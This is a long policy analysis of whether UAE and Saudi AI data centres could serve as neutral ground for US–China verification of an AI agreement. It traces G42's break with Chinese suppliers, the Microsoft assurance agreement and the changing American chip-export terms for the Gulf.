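# Gulf AI Data Centres as Neutral Ground Between the United States and China

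## What it would mean for a Gulf state to be neutral ground

The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States and China. Both countries do business with both powers, and some observers describe the region as a neutral hub for AI. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit their AI work, each would want to check that the other was complying, and a Gulf state might seem a natural place to do some of the checking. Could American and Chinese officials both supervise a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and would either government believe what its officials learned there?

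The word "neutral" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that a state trades with both powers, that it is allied with neither, or that both trust it as a place of inspection. A state can be neutral in one sense but not another. For example, it can sell to both powers even if neither would trust it with secrets. An ally of one power could perhaps still host inspectors from the other, provided the inspectors brought their own instruments and never had to rely on the host's word. For an AI agreement, the relevant kind of neutral host is a third state where both powers accept a shared or jointly inspected facility.

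### What a shared data centre would be for

The least demanding role for a Gulf state is to be an open market, where Chinese firms build or rent data centres in one place, American firms do so in another, and neither government sees inside the other country's facilities. Dubai already works this way to some extent. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, opened its second data centre there in October 2025, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Trump's AI thaw*. The host only has to keep both sets of customers without provoking either power into cutting it off.

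Supervised compute is a much bigger request. "Compute" is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. Here, compute is supervised when the United States and China both have the right to monitor how a working data centre uses it. The host would have to admit officials from both rival states and keep admitting them during a crisis, when one state might press it to stop. The companies renting the machines would have to accept this monitoring.

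*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could make monitoring more precise. Devices in selected data centres would help to verify claims about how a developer trained a model, such as how much compute and data it used and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the model has. The paper notes that the devices reveal nothing about data centres that lack them. Beijing could learn what happened in a supervised hall in Abu Dhabi, but not what happened in Texas. This is a serious limit because most of the machines are outside the Gulf. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, cites an estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, around 15 gigawatts. Supervised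 compute in the Gulf would therefore be useful mainly for work that both powers had agreed to do there, or as a trial of methods that they might later allow at home.

A verification site has a narrower purpose. Suppose the United States claims that a model it trained at home stayed under an agreed limit. The United States is then the prover, the state that shows it is complying, and China is the verifier. Someone checks the claim at the site, perhaps on equipment that both sides have already examined. The site need not train models or serve customers, so it would probably need far less electricity than a commercial campus. The host must not read, leak or alter the data that passes through the site, and both governments must believe that it won't.

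The host's consent is only one of several that neutral ground would need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by whose cooperation they require: some work without help from the suspected state, some need that state to grant access, and some need chip manufacturers to take part. Inspections that could catch a forbidden training run would probably need both access and chips that log their own activity, so the manufacturers would have to cooperate too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds two conditions on the building. It should do only AI work, because other power-hungry computing would interfere with methods that rely on measuring electricity use, and it should be away from sensitive military facilities, where a visiting inspector might see military secrets.

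### Chips, licences and Washington's hold

An AI data centre is a warehouse of specialised chips. *AI data centers*, a tracking project by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the power draw of the largest to that of small cities. Most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia, whose GB300 is planned for the main Emirati project. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, makes the rival Ascend series.

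These chips are used for training, the long computation that produces a model from data, and for inference, which is running the model afterwards to answer a question or write a piece of code. An agreement about the most powerful AI would probably focus mostly on training, and the Gulf has less training to inspect than its building plans suggest. *The Landlord Question*, Marks's analysis for the research institute AGSI, points out that American AI developers have committed to getting most of their training compute through 2027 from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google. It finds that the training partnerships announced for Saudi Arabia are thin and that the contracts for inference are substantially larger.

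Sending advanced chips to the Gulf generally requires an export licence, which is government permission to ship a particular product to a particular user in a particular country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants these licences under the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when a licence is needed based on the product, destination and user.

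Whatever the size or power supply of a Gulf data centre, the number of chips that Washington licenses determines how much of it can be used. Nellis, reporting for Reuters in May 2025, cited an analyst's estimate that a server with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts (MW) would power roughly 100,000 chips, excluding the power for cooling. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) recounts that in 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 such chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies. The full 35,000 would use about 68 MW.

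Gulf states have few good alternatives to Nvidia's chips. According to EnterpriseAM's report, no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell generation for training, and chips from the American firms AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals. Chinese chips would cause trouble with Washington. Alexander explains that it has tried to limit the use of certain Huawei Ascend chips on the ground that Huawei developed them illegally with American technology.

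The United States keeps its hold over buyers after delivery, because data centres need new chips as old ones fall behind and buyers must keep returning for more. Since July 2026 two Emirati companies have been able to buy chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027 on present terms, and Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added restrictions meant to stop companies from using overseas data centres to get round the chip controls, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

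All this affects who may enter the building. Marks raises the case of Chinese tenants. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, has said that it will not build on Chinese technology, but that promise does not prevent it from renting American chips to Chinese customers. Washington might later require it to drop those customers as a condition of further supply. Chinese inspectors would be a harder case because they would want to examine the hardware closely, and a Gulf government probably could not admit them to a hall full of Nvidia chips without American agreement. Beijing would also have reason to question how firmly a host would resist American pressure while waiting for Washington to approve its next shipment.

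### Who is building, and why there

The central Emirati company is G42, an AI and data-centre group formed in 2018 by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, its chairman and a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler. G42 began with Chinese ties and later gave them up for American ones, and Microsoft now owns a $1.5 billion stake in it and holds a seat on its board. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, G42's subsidiary Khazna runs the buildings, while Core42 operates the chips, in the UAE and abroad. Khazna has 29 data centres in the country, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, set up MGX as the investment arm of the same effort, with a target of $100 billion in assets. MGX has invested in the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

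Saudi Arabia has concentrated its effort in Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025.

Electricity is the main attraction for all of them. Marks cites figures from a Saudi energy research centre that put the kingdom's tariff for cloud computing at 4.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with roughly 9 cents for American industry, and the saving over a data centre's lifetime at 30%. He is cautious about these figures because they describe existing power stations. In the centre's high-growth scenario, AI data centres would use up to 11.6% of Saudi electricity by 2030, and a subsidy the state can afford when they use 1% may become a burden at that level. The heat also raises costs. Alexander reports that data centres in the region use about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with a world average of 1.54.

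Speed may matter as much as price. American developers face crowded grids and local campaigns that have blocked or delayed dozens of projects. In the Gulf, the state controls most of the power supply, land is easy to get and, according to Alexander, political protest is rare. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted in Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025), expects the region to help bridge a three-to-five-year energy shortage in America. The Gulf also has capital. Its sovereign funds manage over $5 trillion, and Alexander estimates that 1 GW of data-centre capacity costs $10–20 billion or more.

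The region's ties to China are older than its present dealings with American AI companies. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes nearly a decade in which Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent set up data centres and supplied telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. This history is the only one of the region's attractions with much bearing on inspection, since advantages such as cheap power do not make meter readings more believable. Even so, it shows familiarity more than trust.

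Most of the capacity has not been built yet. An industry count that Alexander cites found around 1 GW installed or under construction in the Gulf at the end of 2024, with about 40% in each of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Most of it was for ordinary cloud computing. By October 2026, the wider Middle East had roughly 1 GW in operation, 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning, according to property-industry data in EnterpriseAM's report. The two counts cover different areas and define capacity differently, so comparing them does not show a trend.

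The largest single plan is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. In late November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the project as under construction and projected the full gigawatt for early 2028. The plan for the rest of the campus may change, because Iranian attacks on data centres in the region have led the UAE to consider a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites. That would also give any future inspector more sites to monitor. Humain is aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034, but Marks doubts that there will be enough Western customers to fill that capacity.

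### Who calls the Gulf neutral

The phrase "neutral AI hub" comes from ECFR, which uses it to describe a commercial strategy. In ECFR's account, the Gulf states cultivate ties with the United States, China, Europe and emerging economies at the same time, and offer companies from rival blocs a place to work without political friction. They want investment, researchers and training runs. ECFR's description does not include one power examining the other's work.

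Alexander also uses neutrality to mean the Gulf's good relations with both sides. He sees it as a selling point to poorer countries that need computing power. G42, for example, offers what it calls digital embassies, which let a government store data and run programs in another country while keeping legal authority over them. This requires a customer to trust a supplier it has chosen, which is different from verification, where the verifier starts out suspecting that someone is hiding something.

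Emirati officials have used the word "trusted" rather than "neutral". Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, told a conference in November 2026 that the UAE aims to be "the world's most trusted digital hub", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He was talking about protecting substations, cables and remote access to equipment. Good security would help a verification site, since neither power would send sensitive records to a place that thieves could get into, but it would not settle whether the host favours one side.

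The UAE and Saudi Arabia are clearly allied with the United States. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally, and in January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the AI supply chain. Some of the strongest advocates of Gulf computing see this alignment as its purpose. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) calls the emerging bargain "compute-for-alignment", in which the Gulf gets chips and a place in the American technology system in return for committing itself to that system. His earlier paper for the Middle East Institute, *From Crude to Compute* (2025), envisions the Gulf as a third great centre of computing power beside the United States and China, but one aligned commercially and technically with American firms. He allows for a longer and more complicated route through Beijing if Washington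 were to drop out.

There appears to be no official proposal for a Gulf verification site, and no published research design that names a Gulf state as the location, though this is hard to prove because governments might discuss the idea privately for some time. Existing proposals rely on other arrangements. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence services, alongside a joint technical body. ECFR suggests "data embassies" in the Gulf, where European companies would use Gulf computing power under European law. These would answer to a single outside authority, and no rival government would have a right to inspect them.

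## 2018 to 2024: G42's Chinese ties and how it gave them up

For its first five years, G42 relied on Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, until American officials pressed it to stop. G42 is the clearest case so far of a Gulf company trying to work with both the United States and China in AI and finding that it could not. Its change of course was also an early test of inspection, because American officials wanted to know whether the Chinese equipment had been removed.

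### Business with China before 2023

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had Chinese business ties before G42 existed. He helped lead Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. According to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as executive director and signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017. The magazine could not establish what the Beijing subsidiary did. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, says that DarkMatter broke up after a 2019 scandal over its hacking and surveillance, and that G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

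G42 then built Chinese ties of its own. Huawei provided G42's technology infrastructure, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Fortune (2023). G42 worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing and an Emirati genome project, and with the drug maker Sinopharm on vaccine trials. In 2022 it launched the 42X Fund, a $10 billion technology fund headquartered in Shanghai. EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate* reports that a former head of strategic investments at JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, ran the Shanghai office. The fund bought shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, for almost $100 million, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 acquires share in ByteDance at $220 billion valuation*. G42 also held stakes in the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor.

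In a statement that AFP reported in January 2024 and Space War carried, G42 said its partnerships around the world included "some Chinese companies" and that such dealings were standard practice in the industry. The dispute is over what passed to China through these Chinese partnerships.

### What American officials feared

American officials worried that advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, spoke to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, about G42's cooperation with Chinese companies. The CIA had also written a classified report on Xiao.

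A company could pass American AI technology to China without shipping anything. CSIS points out that customers can use AI chips remotely, so a Chinese company could run its programs on American chips in Abu Dhabi. Model weights, the values of a model's parameters, are even easier to move, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A search for missing chips would therefore not detect the most likely kinds of leak.

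G42 denied the New York Times report. It told Bloomberg News that since 2022 its strategy had been to align fully with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). That is hard to reconcile with the fund it launched in Shanghai in 2022, or with the Chinese shares that, by its own account, it kept until November 2023. Perhaps G42 was referring only to new technology partnerships, not passive investments, but the statement as reported does not make that distinction.

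The most detailed public accusations came from Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary dated 3 January 2024, published by the committee (2024), he wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked Commerce to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Ten of the 13 had a Chinese city in their names.

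Gallagher based his argument on Xiao's and G42's business connections. Xiao held posts in a network of Emirati and Chinese companies, some of which, Gallagher wrote, supported the Chinese military. G42 also dealt with Huawei and BGI, and BIS had put subsidiaries of BGI on the Entity List in March 2023. Gallagher concluded that technology from Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI was at serious risk of reaching G42's Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei might get round export controls by renting G42's computers. The letter gives no example of American equipment reaching China through G42, and part of it relies on documents that the committee reviewed but did not publish with it.

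In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted communications about China's plans for G42. Beijing reportedly hoped to use its relationship with the company to steal American technology and AI algorithms. If the report is right, it is good evidence of what Beijing wanted, but it does not show that G42 helped or that any theft succeeded.

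The most serious allegation against G42 is that its technology helped China improve its missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's summary of the report, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, says the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent" (The Week, *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used*, 2025).

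The missile story depends on unnamed sources, and no document has appeared to support or refute it. It concerns events before the divestment, so even if true, it does not show that G42 later broke its promises to Washington. It would help explain why American officials were so insistent in 2023, since they would already have had the intelligence by then.

### From the 2023 talks to the sale of Chinese holdings

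Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that G42 and BIS reached an understanding in private talks in 2023 that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. The report does not specify the measures, but adding G42 to the Entity List would have been an obvious one, and it could have been ruinous for a company that wanted to build its business on Nvidia chips.

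A second channel ran through the CIA. In 2023 the agency sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether it was safe to let G42 have advanced American technology. He also came to tell Emirati officials what changes Washington expected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's account. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which draws on the same account, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks.

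The dispute became public on 27 November 2023 with the New York Times investigation. In early December, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides. We can't." Fortune (2023) interpreted this as G42 siding with the United States.

G42 sold its shares in Chinese companies at about the same time, though the public learned of it later. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023 to make its position clear. The 42X Fund announced in February 2024 that it had sold all its investments in China, and Xiao said that G42 no longer needed any physical presence there. Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). If G42's dates are right, Gallagher's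 January letter cannot have caused the sales, but the understanding with BIS could have.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi asset manager, had taken over the 42X Fund from a G42 subsidiary, and that the fund still held shares in ByteDance and JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees Lunate and chairs G42. EnterpriseAM's summary describes a change of manager, while CSIS describes a transfer of the holdings themselves. Neither gives a price or identifies a buyer for the xFusion and Honor shares.

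A CSIS paper calls the share transfer more of a reorganisation than a true divestment, which seems fair as far as the shares are concerned. G42 could truthfully say that it no longer owned them, but Sheikh Tahnoon had influence over them both before and after the transfer. The shares were probably the least dangerous of G42's Chinese ties for American technology, since owning a small part of ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to a data centre. The transfer matters more for how to interpret Emirati assurances, because a promise about one company may leave the rest of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire free to do what that company has given up.

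### Microsoft and the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

Microsoft announced its investment in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a New York Times report cited by GZERO Media. G42 and Khazna were soon building three data centres for Microsoft in the UAE, all for inference. CSIS's figures suggest that these would hold between 80,000 and 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a generation older than the Blackwell chips G42 later sought.

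The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is a contract between two companies despite its name. Microsoft described it as an agreement with G42, drawn up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, that gave both governments a binding assurance. On that description, G42 owes its duties to Microsoft. The American government has less direct control over G42, through the export licences that Microsoft needs for the chips.

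There appears to be no public text of the agreement. Microsoft's announcement commits both companies to American and international law on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, but says little about how. More detail comes from a Semafor report of September 2024, which the CSIS authors cite, and from documents that G42 showed them. Together these cover several kinds of control:

- **Hardware.** The data centres that Microsoft operates with G42 reportedly use military-grade encryption. G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance.
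- **Models.** Microsoft restricted transfers of sensitive technology in the first phase of the deal. A second phase would involve restricted chips and model weights, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.
- **Customers.** G42 needs Microsoft's permission before it shares the technology with other governments or with armed forces. It also told the CSIS authors that it checks customers' identities, with special attention to anyone training the most advanced models.
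- **Reporting.** Under its American licence conditions, G42 must keep records, accept inspections and tell BIS if it fails to comply.

G42 also said it had voluntarily adopted over 100 security controls from a standard American government list. Not all these measures come from the agreement with Microsoft, and public accounts do not always make clear which do. The CSIS paper described many of them as ordinary practice for a commercial data centre. It could not establish whether the controls would stop a determined state, because it had no details of how G42 carried them out.

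Contractors to the US Defense Department audit the data centres for security gaps that China could exploit, according to the Semafor report. That is a stronger check than a company's own assurance, but outsiders do not know how often the auditors come, which systems they can access or what they have found.

The consequences of a breach are also unclear. Microsoft called the agreement binding, but its announcement sets out no penalties or procedure for settling disputes. Microsoft could presumably withhold services that G42 depends on, but it also owns part of G42 and uses its data centres, so it would lose money by punishing G42 severely. BIS has no such conflict, and its power to deny G42 future chips may do more to keep G42 compliant than anything in the contract.

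A G42 executive complained to CSIS that complying with the controls made the company's prices too high and that it was losing customers to companies with looser rules. He wanted Washington to impose the same requirements everywhere. His complaint is mild evidence that G42 was following at least some of the controls, since rules a company ignores rarely drive its customers away.

### Objections in Congress

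Some members of Congress thought the administration was moving too fast. On 10 July 2024 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, wrote to Sullivan about the deal. They accepted the aim of limiting Chinese influence but objected to an "unprecedented transfer" of sensitive technology before the administration had consulted Congress or set clear rules (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

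They wanted the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, to report on G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any technology was transferred. They also asked for a briefing on the safeguards and argued that the second phase would need much stronger ones than the first.

McCaul and Moolenaar did not believe the divestment had settled the matter. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked bodies, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls. The letter does not name these bodies, so nobody outside government could check the claim. They also pointed out that the UAE's president had recently visited Beijing and reportedly discussed cooperation on AI, the technology Washington was considering sending to the UAE.

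Relations with the committees got worse when the UAE stopped congressional staff from meeting G42. Reuters reported the refusal in July 2024 (reposted as WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*). A committee spokesperson said it had given the committee "even more concerns" and that Congress would get more involved. G42 referred questions about the cancelled meetings to the Emirati government. Xiao had described G42 as a commercial company when he explained its break with China, but the state decided whom it could meet. Foreign inspectors in a G42 data centre would also have to deal with that state control.

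The administration replied that the deal had pushed Huawei out. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called it a "positive development" for that reason at an event in June 2024, according to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. Chhabra said that Washington wanted reliable digital infrastructure in countries where it had a large military or economic presence, and that Microsoft offered an alternative to Huawei. He was concerned about Chinese equipment in an allied country's networks, while the committees were concerned about American technology leaking out. A deal could easily reduce the first danger while increasing the second. Despite the committees' objections, the United States reportedly approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in late 2024.

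### Pressure or preference

Xiao's remarks of December 2023 suggest that G42 had no choice but to give up its Chinese ties. In April 2024, though, the company told Bloomberg that it had simply wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies, which were American.

There is strong evidence that the United States pressured G42. American officials threatened the company in private in the same year that it announced its break with Chinese suppliers, and the CIA's representative in Abu Dhabi was passing on Washington's demands. One G42 executive told CSIS that the company was "just collateral damage" in America's contest with China. An Emirati official said that the government was reluctant to separate further from China until Washington gave it a clear path to better treatment under the export rules. Wanting something in return for further steps suggests that the government was not turning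 away from Chinese technology purely on its merits.

But the threat would have been much weaker if Chinese companies could have supplied comparable chips in the same numbers. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS researchers that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to separate from China in AI. The researchers warned that if this lead disappeared, the UAE might turn back to Chinese suppliers, as it had for 5G networks.

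G42 gave up the Huawei equipment in its data centres, which was the tie that most worried American officials and which American companies could replace with better products. The ByteDance shares were a good investment with no American replacement, and they seem to have stayed under Emirati management. Wider trade with China also continued, and one Emirati strategist called a complete break "anathema". G42 separated from China about as far as it had to in order to get American chips. On this evidence, Washington did force a choice, but only in AI, and G42 accepted it because the American offer was worth more.

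Microsoft officials argued that the choice would soon be hard to reverse, because once G42's customers had built their systems on American cloud services, moving back to Huawei would be too expensive. The CSIS paper questioned this, because large AI companies have enough engineers to change platforms, and G42 was already trying to make its services work on several kinds of chip. But G42's main alternatives to Nvidia were Cerebras and Qualcomm, which are also American, so using their chips would leave it just as dependent on Washington.

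### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can confirm very little about the removal of Chinese hardware. The best public evidence comes from Microsoft officials, who told CSIS that their staff had visited G42's facilities and watched Huawei equipment being stripped out and discarded. The staff had technical knowledge, but they worked for a company that wanted the deal to go ahead. Seeing some equipment removed does not show that all of it was, or where it went.

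Even the value of the Chinese hardware G42 removed is uncertain. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth, although another admitted that much of it had already depreciated considerably. The Wall Street Journal later put the Huawei equipment at about $150 million, according to a summary by NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site. The larger figure covers all Chinese hardware and may be based on the original purchase price, so both could be right. Independently checked inventories from before and after the removal would resolve the question, but G42 does not seem to have published any.

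Beijing has retaliated against other countries that removed Chinese equipment, but it did not publicly complain about G42. The CSIS paper suggests that China and the UAE may have had a quiet understanding. Alternatively, Beijing may have seen little to gain from quarrelling with a major trading partner over ageing machines.

CSIS researchers toured one of the data centres. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and they found no reason to dispute this. A guided tour can show what equipment is in a room that day, but not who is using the chips from abroad. The researchers also doubted that commercial security would be enough against state-backed attackers as AI became more capable.

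G42 let the US government check its data centres and staff, according to NEWSru.co.il's summary, and American intelligence could compare the findings with G42's promises. When the two did not match, Gannon hinted at the problem to G42's leaders. The hints probably got some problems fixed quickly, but they may also have taught G42 which of its Chinese contacts the Americans could detect. Gannon's critics in Washington believed he had become too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped the administration ignore signs of continuing Chinese ties.

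Those doubts remain. In 2025 Commerce Department staff advised against easing controls on the UAE and listed G42's use of Huawei equipment and services among the risks, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the Russian news site Mail.ru. If they were describing current use, the removal was incomplete or covered only some of G42's operations. In 2026 the State Department was more favourable, acknowledging G42's progress in building a "Regulated Technology Environment" that was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The two departments may have been judging different things, since G42 could keep Chinese equipment away from its American chips while still using it elsewhere.

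All the known checks on G42 were for Washington's benefit. Chinese officials had no recognised part in them and no way to learn what the auditors found. With Microsoft's president on its board and Pentagon contractors checking its security, G42 may reassure American officials, but Beijing has little reason to accept it as an impartial host.

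## 2025: the American terms for AI chips in the Gulf

In 2025 the United States abandoned worldwide limits on AI chips and began making deals with individual governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could hope to buy far more chips than before, but Washington set conditions on who may run, rent and inspect them. Those conditions largely determine whether a Gulf government has any computing power of its own to offer for a neutral purpose.

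### From single licences to country deals

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It extended the controls to the Gulf the following year because officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it needed licences to sell some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some in the Middle East, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*.

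A general rule followed in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. These groups set how favourably BIS treats each destination. The rule covered both Saudi Arabia and the UAE. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* notes that the UAE was in D:4, and BIS did not move it to A:5 until July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

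The 2023 rule let Washington approve or refuse each chip sale to the Gulf. Lennart Heim, of the research institute RAND, said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Microsoft needed a licence to equip a data centre in the UAE, and that G42 needed another to import chips from the American company Cerebras. G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware suppliers within two months of the rule, so the licence requirement was probably part of the pressure on it.

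On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which put every country in one of three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could have chips without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could have none. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. As Heim explained, sellers could supply chips to this tier in three ways:

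- For orders below the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s, they had to notify BIS and could expect approval.
- For larger orders, they needed a licence, and the chips counted towards a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s that all sellers shared.
- For the biggest projects, the data-centre operator could apply to become a "verified end user". It had to meet security standards, account for its chips twice a year and let BIS inspect its sites.

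American companies had an advantage in the third route. Microsoft could get one approval for the whole middle tier, whereas G42 would have needed a new one for each country. Heim called the rule's security requirements for model weights unprecedented, but he pointed out that the rule did not stop a Chinese company from connecting remotely to chips in a middle-tier country.

The diffusion rule never took full effect. Exporters had 120 days to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advanced compute resources*, so its main requirements would have started on 15 May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them. It promised a formal repeal and, later, a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in Riyadh that the Biden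 controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. On 15 May, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a deal with the UAE.

The withdrawal removed the caps but left the 2023 licence requirement in place. The new country deals were therefore promises about how generously Washington would grant licences, and it could still delay or refuse any licence.

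### The May 2025 framework with the UAE

The two governments called their deal the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project is the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus, a 10-square-mile site that G42 will operate with help from several American companies, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The governments also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress, according to the department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The group first met ten months later, on 26 March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

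Neither government announced how many chips the UAE could buy. The most repeated figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from unnamed sources. Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, that a draft agreement ran at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Bloomberg's reporters gave the same total and split, so the figures probably reflect a real draft, but Freifeld's sources warned that the terms could still change.

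Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that G42's share over the life of the deal would be the equivalent of 1–1.5 million H100s, around four times its allowance under the Biden administration's diffusion rule. That implies an allowance of 250,000–375,000 H100s under the rule, well above the national cap of 50,000, so the comparison presumably includes the separate, higher limits for verified end users.

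One year's quota of 500,000 chips would fill almost all of the campus's 1 GW first phase. At the power draw that Reuters reported for a server of 72 GB300 chips, the quota would need about 970 MW before cooling. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects the first phase to support only around 100,000 chips. That number fits the first 200 MW better than the full gigawatt.

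The matching investment is official, but accounts of its terms differ. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Under that wording, the UAE could meet its commitment by lending money to someone else's project. Freifeld's sources described a stricter duty, under which G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE.

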